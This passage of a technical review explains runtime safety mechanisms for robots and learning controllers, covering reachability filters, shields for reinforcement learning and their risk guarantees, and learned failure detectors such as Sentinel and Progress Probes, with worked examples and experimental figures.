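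A neural network can represent the value function without a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation as closely as possible at randomly chosen states. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary accurately as systems become more complex. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues, who wrote that paper, also applied their method to small racing cars with more than 16,000 input values.

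However, the result is no longer certain. According to *ConDR* (2026), these networks give the exact value function only if the remaining error is zero everywhere. A small error near the boundary can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. ConDR therefore trains the network to overestimate the set of unsafe states, which makes the filter more cautious.

### Filters that learn from images

For many robots, even the margin is hard to define. No simple formula describes when an open bag is about to spill, for example. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier learns which latent states show a failure, and reachability analysis then identifies the states from which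 failure is inevitable. When the robot approaches one of these states, a learned safety policy overrides its usual controller to keep the contents in the bag.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change what counts as a failure while the robot is running, by specifying it with an image. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a navigation filter to reproduce a barrier function's behaviour from the robot's own observations alone.

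A filter must also distinguish obstacles from objects that the robot is supposed to touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. The filter uses the model's attention weights to identify the intended target and removes that object from the list of obstacles. It updates the list at every step, so an object can become an obstacle again when the target changes.

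*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator, rather than a learned model, to predict the consequences of actions. The share of safe episodes rose in all eight combinations of robot controller and benchmark, by between 11.5 and 30.8 percentage points. In one set of 500 episodes, it rose from 40.4 to 63.4 per cent, as the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe ones unsafe. More than a third of these episodes were still unsafe, even though the filter's predictions were exact. A filter that relies on a learned world model would also be affected by errors in the model's predictions.

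Those errors can make a filter act too late. In a simulated task where a robot pours blocks, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) found that an ordinary latent filter overestimated safety. The filter waited because its world model predicted a favourable outcome, and the robot failed when the blocks behaved less favourably. The paper proposes preparing for a range of outcomes, including bad ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts this range during operation. When recent predictions have been inaccurate, the filter uses a wider set of possible latent states and acts on the least safe one.

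The opposite error is to block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) traces some of these errors to information missing from the latent state. For example, if the latent state doesn't record whether a cup is full, a filter calibrated to avoid spills will also block tilting an empty cup. The study compared adding a safety classifier to a finished world model, including safety labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder for safety. The separate encoder blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

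A robot can also obey its filter and still fail at its task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that take their constraints from written instructions. Some robots jittered in front of an obstacle because their main controller kept following a fixed plan. In another task, the filter usually made the robot stack blocks in the required order, but the arm often knocked into blocks it had already placed, which the filter's constraints did not prohibit. Less often, the safety policy moved the arm out of the camera's view, which left the filter with less information.

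### Choosing between switching and filtering

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simple moving object that started at rest, 1.75 units from a wall. Its main controller always commanded full acceleration. Both methods prevented a collision. The switching systems jumped between full acceleration and full braking, while the filters reduced the acceleration gradually. The filters were slightly more cautious because the α term limits the command before the object reaches the boundary.

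In principle, a filter based on an explicit barrier function needs no fallback controller. But an unexpected disturbance can push the system into a state where the filter finds no permitted command, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a fallback anyway. The black-box Simplex design handles a failed calculation better because it already has a checked plan.

Sources disagree about whether chatter is a problem with switching or with filtering. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and present filtering as the smoother alternative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a weakness of filters and recommends Simplex for systems with limited computing power. The disagreement may be partly about terms, since some mechanisms that researchers call safety filters leave commands unchanged until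 the system reaches the boundary, then switch to a safety policy. The latent filter in the block-pouring study works this way.

Switching is easier to certify because engineers check a simple rule and a few planned manoeuvres instead of an optimisation that runs continuously. The first published standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft used the Simplex architecture. Switching is therefore the more natural choice when interventions are rare and a safe manoeuvre is obvious. A filter is more useful when the system often works close to its limits, as a robot arm does in a crowded space, because repeated emergency stops would make the task impossible.

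### When the sensors are wrong

Both methods calculate from the measured state, so an unrecognised measurement error invalidates both guarantees. Suppose the car's sensor overestimates every distance by 5 metres. The Simplex module in the earlier example switches at a measured 38.2 metres, when the real distance is 33.2 metres and the car needs 35. At a real distance of 25 metres, only immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared can prevent a collision, but the filter calculates h as 5 and requires braking at only 6.

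If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can subtract 5 metres from every reading, though the car will then sometimes brake earlier than necessary. With learned perception, the error is harder to bound because it varies with the scene. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that a fixed margin can be too small when the error grows. Some filters adjust their margins, but beyond a certain error they guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. For the car, this enlarged set could include states from which it can no longer stop in time.

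*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) converts measurement errors into equivalent errors in the command, so engineers can use existing methods for imprecise actuators. But if they set the correction terms too high, tiny changes in the measured state produce drastic changes in the command.

A separate fallback controller doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that drawing the controllers as separate boxes in a diagram does not make them independent. Engineers have to examine what the controllers share, including sensors, power supplies, processors and communication links. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions no longer hold, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact.

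Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that look for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range, and stop the protective mechanism from acting on them. The right response then depends on the machine. A car that has lost its distance sensor can still brake to a halt, but an aircraft that has lost its attitude measurements may have no manoeuvre it can safely perform without them. The car's constant 5-metre error would probably pass both checks, because the signal keeps arriving and every reading looks reasonable.

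## Shields: blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

When a Simplex module intervenes, it hands control to a fallback controller. A shield interferes less, because it blocks only the unsafe actions and lets the main controller choose among the rest. To build a shield, designers must work out which actions are safe in each state. If the system has finitely many states and actions, they can do this exactly by solving a game.

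### Solving a safety game

The designers need a safety property and a finite model that lists the states and the possible outcomes of each action. They treat the problem as a game that the controller plays against the environment. In each round, the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses one of that action's possible outcomes. The controller loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Few environments are actually hostile, but a controller that can beat a hostile one is safe under any outcomes the model allows.

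The algorithm works backwards from failure:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states are recoverable, and game theorists call them the winning region. Each has at least one action that leads only to unmarked states, and the shield permits exactly those actions. The computing time grows only linearly with the size of the model, according to the 2025 review of shields by Könighofer and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*.

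*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, a controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed, but to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The water level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed.

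In whole litres, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Towards overflow | Towards running dry |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Level 100 or more | Level 0 |
| Marked in round 1 | Valve must stay open 1 more second, level 98 or more | Valve must stay closed 1 more second, level 1 |
| Marked in round 2 | Valve must stay open 2 more seconds, level 96 or more | Valve must stay closed 2 more seconds, level 2 or less |
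| Action blocked | Opening at 94 or more | Closing at 3 or less |

If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the level can reach 96 after one second, 98 after two and 100 after three, and the valve can't close before then. The state is not marked, because the controller can leave the valve closed. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed likewise prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres and, when the tank runs low, keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Their game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

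There is a proof that such a shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out.

The proof does not cover environments that break the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such game as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work where the model holds. If a leak drains 3 litres in one second, which the model rules out, their shield therefore permits every action from then on. An engineer would probably want an alarm at that moment, like the one Predictive Varanus gives when it rejects a trace.

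### What a shield does to a learner

Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries others to improve its estimates, and these may be harmful.

A shield placed before the agent removes unsafe actions from its options. The agent then faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions, so an algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with one. This holds in general only if the agent also observes the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve must keep its setting. The learning algorithm must also accept a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do.

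A shield placed after the agent works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. However, it can mislead an agent that is still learning. If the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed, the reward that follows results from keeping it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either giving the rejected action a penalty or crediting it with the reward that the substitute earned. With the second method, the agent may come to prefer an unsafe action because the shield always replaces it with a good one.

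An agent can submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. The shielded agents that submitted a single action or received penalties were safe but took longer routes.

In the other tests, a simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and made no difference to the score. In the water tank test, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. These are small simulated problems, and all the reported times for computing a shield were two seconds or less.

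The shield has to stay in place after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. The shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. An agent that has never collided has had little chance to learn what leads to collisions. The researchers tried to correct this by penalizing the agent for every action the shield blocked, but the final policies were still mostly less safe.

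### Random environments

In many systems, no action is completely safe. A gust of wind could always blow a delivery drone into a building, and a shield designed for the worst gust at every moment might keep the drone on the ground. Designers can instead model the system as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each outcome, and have the shield block only the actions that are too risky.

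For each action, they calculate the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next h steps. Write m_h(s) for this probability in state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and m_0(s) is 0 for every other state. The risk of taking action a is then

r_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. For a state that is not unsafe, m_h(s) is the smallest of these risks. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a threshold ε.

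Suppose that flying past a building gives the drone a 5 per cent chance of being blown close to the wall, and that even the best response there fails 20 per cent of the time. If everything else is safe, the risk of flying past is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A shield with a threshold of 0.03 allows the action, while one with a threshold of zero blocks it.

In a drone simulation in the 2025 review, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 still let the drone fly through the gap, but further from the walls. The agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or an agent whose shield had a threshold of zero, which took a long detour.

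Designers usually limit the number of steps because a small risk that never goes away becomes a near certainty over an unlimited run. The review suggests basing this limit on mission length, battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes.

### How permitted risks add up

A threshold of this kind limits the risk of each decision, but not of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this in the review with a run of four steps. At each step, action A is safe and action B fails with probability 0.1. The shield is meant to keep the probability of failure at or below 10 per cent. It permits B at the first step because an agent that takes B once and A from then on stays within that limit. It permits B again at each later step because its calculation ignores risks the agent has already survived. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

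Longer runs make the problem worse. With a permitted risk of 0.001 a step, the probability of failure over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, designers would have to set the limit at about 0.00001 a step. These figures assume that the agent takes the maximum permitted risk at every step. A learner will do so only if the risk increases its reward, but it often does, as with the drone's short route through the gap.

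Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask whether a better shield could avoid this. It would have to be safe (keep every agent's probability of failure within the limit) and fully permissive (never interfere with an agent that already meets the limit). The shield from the safety game has both properties when the limit is zero. But for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states for which no shield has both (their Theorem 3).

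The proof can be illustrated with a drone that the wind blows into a left or a right street with equal probability. Each street has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50 per cent. One agent takes the shortcut only in the left street, and another only in the right. Each crashes half the time, so a fully permissive shield must allow both agents. A third agent takes the shortcut in both streets. It behaves exactly like the first agent in the left street and exactly like the second in the right, so the shield must allow both shortcuts to this agent too, and it always crashes.

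The difficulty is that the limit applies to everything the agent might do, while the shield observes only one run. It has to make some assumption about the street the drone did not enter. Heck and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It permits both shortcuts and can't guarantee the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst. It guarantees the limit but permits neither shortcut.
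- A saturated shield permits one of the shortcuts and always blocks the other. It guarantees the limit, and it can't permit any further policy without breaking it.

To approach a saturated shield in practice, Heck and colleagues start with one that permits only the safest actions. They then go through recorded decisions one at a time and permit each if even the riskiest agent the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. The order matters because permitting the left shortcut first rules out the right one. The records can come from old logs or from the shielded agent's own runs, but in the second case the shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the left shortcut when the drone was in the left street and the right one when it was in the right street, which would bring back the original problem.

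The shields were tested on four simulated problems. The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Problem and limit | No shield | No avoidable risk | Fixed extra risk per decision | Built from own runs | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.4% | 10.0% / 20.2% |
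| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 83.9% | 5.0% / 84.8% |
| Drone, small model, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Drone, large model, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per decision was unpredictable. In two of these rows it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit, and in the corridor it blocked almost everything. On the large drone model it met the limit and allowed more actions than the new shields did. The new shields always guarantee the limit, but they don't always allow many more actions than a shield that accepts no avoidable risk. When an agent moved at random in the small drone model, both kinds of shield allowed about 72 per cent of its actions.

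In most cases, the new shield built from logs needed 40,000 recorded steps to come close to its final level of permissiveness. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second, and the extra memory stayed below 500 megabytes. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The method assumes that all the probabilities in its model are correct.

### Computing the shield during operation

The shields discussed so far analyse every state before the system starts, although the system will never visit most of them. The 2022 *Snake* study by Könighofer and colleagues describes a shield that analyses only the states the system could reach soon.

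The method suits tasks with some time between decisions. A service robot travelling down a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. Before then, the shield builds a small model of the next few steps, including all the moves that other robots might make, and calculates the risk of each choice. If another robot chooses a direction before the first one arrives, the shield can recalculate with fewer possibilities.

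In *Snake*, the decisions come at crossings. The researchers timed 200 shield computations for each number of steps the shield looked ahead. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of a similar problem, in which computing a shield in advance took about six hours, though it looked only 10 steps ahead.

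A shield that looked 15 steps ahead prevented every collision while a simple Q-learning agent was training. With the shield still in place, the agent then won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the shield may not finish before the next decision. The researchers therefore recommend it only where the system can wait. A robot in a corridor can stop, but a car at 20 metres per second would have to start braking. If the shield looks only a few steps ahead, the agent can also end up in a state where every action is dangerous. To reduce this risk, the shield should look further ahead than the next decision point.

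When every option is risky, an absolute threshold might block all of them. The *Snake* study mainly uses a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available and so never blocks that one. This prevents a deadlock, but in a bad enough state the safest action may still be very dangerous.

### Hidden states and unknown probabilities

A controller may not know exactly what state it is in. Suppose the water tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 3 litres. A cautious shield then permits opening the valve only at readings of 90 or less, so that the true level is at most 93, and closing it only at readings of 7 or more, so that the true level is at least 4. Such a shield allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. According to the 2025 review, computing the best policy for a partly hidden environment is hard or even undecidable, meaning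 that no algorithm can solve every case. Cautious shields avoid this problem by permitting fewer actions, and researchers have built them for non-trivial examples.

The probabilities in the model are often unknown too. Engineers can estimate them from samples, but they can underestimate the danger. If an action causes no crash in 1,000 trials, the simplest estimate of the crash probability is zero, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 0.37 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that 1,000 such intervals all contain the true probabilities, engineers must extend each one to about 1 per cent.

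*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such intervals. The calculation again treats the environment as an opponent, this time one that chooses the worst probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the shield keeps the risk over the whole run within the chosen limit.

The shield uses a budget to prevent small risks from accumulating. The run starts with a permitted probability of failure, say 50 per cent. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state so that the average of these budgets, weighted by the states' worst-case probabilities, is no more than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest probability of failure achievable from that state.

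In the two-street example, the agent can assign a budget of 100 per cent to the left street and zero to the right, which averages 50 per cent. It may then take the shortcut on the left but not on the right. It can also reverse the budgets, but it has to decide before the wind blows.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, their shield admits only safe policies and lets an agent earn as much reward as it could with any safe policy. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, though it may seem to, because the two kinds of shield receive different information. The shields in that theorem observe only what the agent has done and what it proposes to do next, whereas the budget also commits the agent in advance to how it will behave in states it may never reach.

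The researchers tested two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when samples were few. The new shields met it in every setting where they could be built, though agents using them earned less reward when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the measurements, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a shield that fails in 2 per cent of runs has a 74 per cent chance of completing 15 without a failure.

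The guarantee still depends on prior knowledge, because samples alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. Engineers must either know in advance which outcomes each action can have or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If a failure is rarer than that minimum, the data may not reveal it. The samples must also cover the dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator. Collecting them on a real machine could cause the accidents that a shield is supposed to prevent.

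Heck and colleagues mention other methods that learn an approximate safety model while the agent trains. These need less preparation, but the model is least reliable early in training, when the agent is exploring most.

### Tools that automate the work

Building a shield used to require expertise in two fields. The engineer had to describe the environment in a formal modelling language, run a separate program from the command line, and write code to connect the resulting table to the learning software. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) consider this an important reason why few reinforcement learning researchers use shields.

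TempestPy is a Python library that computes shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for learning environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and then either hides the unsafe actions from the agent or replaces them. A second tool, MiniGridSafe, provides grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents, and generates the formal model automatically.

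In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the other test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. The results are averages over five runs.

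Pranger and Könighofer describe the guarantee as enforcing the chosen threshold. Unless the threshold is zero, this is true of each action but not of the whole run, because the library assesses every action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. A threshold of 0.01 could therefore allow a total risk much higher than 0.01.

The user still has to write the model for an environment outside MiniGridSafe. The library also stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Its developers plan to use more compact representations and to generate models for robotics simulators.

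### The model, its size and the cost of caution

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model of the system. They argue that this is unavoidable, because judging which actions are safe in a given state requires some knowledge of what the actions do. The model can be rough, as long as it includes everything the real system might do.

If the water tank's inlet can really deliver 3 litres a second instead of the assumed 2, the shield still permits opening at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. If the designers had allowed for 3 litres, the shield would have blocked opening above 90, which would have restricted the controller only slightly. But they can't keep increasing the margin. With an assumed inflow of up to 33 litres a second, opening the valve could overflow the tank from any level above zero. The controller could never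 safely open it, and the tank would eventually run dry, so no shield would exist. The 2025 review suggests relaxing the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

Even with a correct model, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises the other aircraft.

The second limitation is the size of the model a shield can use. According to the review, the best methods handle models with billions of states, and designers can often shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Many machines, including the simulated F-16 with its 16 variables, would still need far more states than that. Researchers have extended shields to continuous systems and groups of agents, but the calculations are harder, and most of the verification problems for groups are undecidable. Most of the tests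 described here use games or grid worlds, and according to the review, researchers have only recently applied shields to robotics and autonomous driving.

A strict shield can also reduce performance. In the slippery corridor, the shield that accepted no avoidable risk allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's actions. The review adds that visiting unsafe states can help a learner to generalise, so blocking them may slow learning. But Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, so the effect may depend on the task. A shield seems to help when avoiding danger is the hardest part of the problem, as with the opponent on patrol, and to hurt performance when the best route passes close to danger.

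A shield that blocks only unsafe actions doesn't make the controller finish its task. It can stop a drone from draining the battery it needs to reach its destination, but the drone may still circle until the last moment it can leave. If the shield makes the drone leave earlier, it may interrupt useful work that the drone would have finished in time.

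## Detectors that learn the signs of coming failure in perception and robot control

A shield needs information about the machine's surroundings, which often comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. In some robots, a network also turns the images directly into movements. Nobody can write down what a correct output from such a network looks like, so engineers build failure detectors from recordings of the network in operation.

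### Why there is no rule to check

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers usually turn a safety objective into a monitor. For example, "the robot must not collide with a human" becomes a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. This works for a factory robot that can stop for everything. But a car's emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian and only slow it for a moving vehicle, and the laser measures only distance, so it can't distinguish the two. A camera image shows the difference, but there is no known formula for which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. A neural network learns this from labelled examples, which are its only specification.

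Robots that learn from human demonstrations have the same problem, because many different movements will put a carrot in a bowl and no rule lists them all. A person can check the bowl afterwards, but a monitor has to predict the outcome while the robot is still moving. The monitor can use the network's inputs, internal activity, or outputs.

### Inputs, activations and outputs

Engineers can monitor inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. They train it on the same images as the main network, so it learns to rebuild familiar scenes well. They then measure the difference between each training image and its copy, and set a threshold that few of these differences exceed. During operation, the monitor passes each new image through the autoencoder and raises an alarm if the difference is above the threshold.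 This method can miss failures because the two networks can learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder may easily rebuild an image that the main network misreads.

Engineers can monitor the network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as they process an image. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a method that runs the training images through the finished network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron in a chosen layer. Together, these ranges form a box. If a neuron stayed between 0 and 3 on the training images and a new image pushes it to 5, the monitor raises an alarm. The check is fast, but the box also contains many combinations of activations that never occurred on the training images, so a later method joins several boxes into a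 more irregular shape. Engineers must also choose which layer to monitor, and according to Ferreira and colleagues there is no agreed way to do this.

Output monitors check a network's output for signs of uncertainty. A network that classifies images usually gives each category a probability p, and the entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With three categories, probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent have an entropy of 0.11, while 40, 30 and 30 per cent have an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy is high. It misses some errors because networks often give a wrong answer a probability close to 100 per cent, which makes the entropy low.

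Monte Carlo dropout is a more thorough check. It processes the image perhaps 20 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. Widely varying answers indicate uncertainty, but 20 passes need 20 times the computation of one.

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. It is also unclear which monitors work best. Ferreira and colleagues report that published results conflict, and that several methods did well in the papers that introduced them but badly in an independent evaluation.

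### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

The autoencoder and the box both test whether an image resembles the training data. Researchers call data that doesn't resemble it "out-of-distribution", and often detect such data as a proxy for detecting errors. Of the 16 methods that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, 12 detect only unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs.

Ferreira and colleagues object that a model can be right about unfamiliar data and wrong about familiar data. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images may still recognise people in winter coats. The best classifier in their survey got about 9 per cent of test images wrong on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Those images came from the same source as the training images, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss these errors.

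Detectors that look for unfamiliar observations can raise alarms even when a robot succeeds. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close a box together. With boxes like those in training, the robots succeeded in 91 per cent of runs. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs had false-alarm rates of 2 to 5 per cent. When the researchers changed the size and proportions of the box, the success rate fell to 41 per cent, and all three detectors raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones. Another detector, which examined the robots' planned actions, caught 99 per cent of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent.

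In another of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, unfamiliarity was a fairly good sign of failure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) paired failed and successful runs of the same task and checked which run in each pair had the higher peak score. In a simulated kitchen with changing conditions, a novelty detector ranked the failed run higher in 80.5 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. It did better than every trained failure detector in the main comparison. On a set of longer tasks, it ranked the failed run higher in 66.3 per cent of pairs and did worse than most of the trained detectors. How well novelty indicates failure therefore depends on the task, and engineers need recorded failures to measure this.

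### Sentinel: erratic plans and lack of progress

Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to monitor policies that learn by imitation and plan several actions at a time. It combines two detectors because a robot can fail by behaving erratically or by consistently doing the wrong thing.

STAC, the detector of erratic behaviour, compares successive plans. If a policy plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and then plans again, the old and new plans overlap for 8 steps. The plans disagree over those steps when a robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. STAC samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets. It needs many samples because a good policy may choose between the two routes at random, so two single plans could disagree even when nothing is wrong. STAC adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when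 the sum passes a threshold.

The other detector is a vision-language model, a large network that interprets images and text. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to knock something over. When the model was given a single image instead of the video in the box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure.

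The real-world test used 20 runs in which a mobile robot pushed a chair, half of them failures.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (either alarm) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only ten failures and ten successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Sentinel's detection rate extends down to 69 per cent, and the interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 45 per cent. Simulations gave better evidence for combining the detectors. When the robots mostly failed without behaving erratically, STAC alone detected 44 per cent of failures. Sentinel detected 93 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

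The detection time is measured from the start of the run, so it is not lead time. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them. In this research, "failure" usually means that the robot did not complete its task, which may do no harm.

### SAFE: learning from failed runs

Sentinel needs only successful runs to set its threshold. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, learns from both successful and failed runs. It monitors vision-language-action models with a small classifier trained on their activations. One version, SAFE-MLP, evaluates each moment separately, while another, SAFE-LSTM, also uses information from earlier moments.

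People usually record only whether a run succeeded, so SAFE applies that label to every moment of the run. Park, Li and colleagues point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) that this mislabels much of the data. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the successful grasp is also labeled a failure.

The alternative trains a detector to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful run, by a set margin, without specifying when the peak should occur. It also finds the moment in each failed run when the score rises most sharply, treats this as the start of the failure, and trains the detector to give higher scores on average after that moment than before it.

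Park and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot arm and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On cube-handling tasks included in training, SAFE-MLP scored 99.2 per cent and the new method 96.6. On cube tasks left out of training, SAFE-MLP scored 79.7 per cent and the new method 91.4. In a kitchen, the new method scored about 97 per cent on both the training tasks and the new ones. SAFE-MLP scored 78.4 per cent on the training tasks and 87.8 on the new ones, so its results seem to depend on which tasks the researchers leave out.

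### Progress Probes: comparing progress with the clock

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, asked whether a policy's activations reveal how much of the task remains. They label each moment t of a successful run of length T with the share of time left, 1 − t/T, and train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate this share. During operation, the monitor takes the probe's estimate, subtracts the share that would be left at that time in an average successful run, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large.

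Suppose successful runs last 200 steps on average. At step 100, half the time should be left. If the probe estimates that 80 per cent of the task remains, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3.

The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, and half of the runs failed. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by different points in the run, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Robometer is a vision-language model that judges progress from video, and for this test it had extra training on the same tasks.

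| Monitor | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average detection time (share of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
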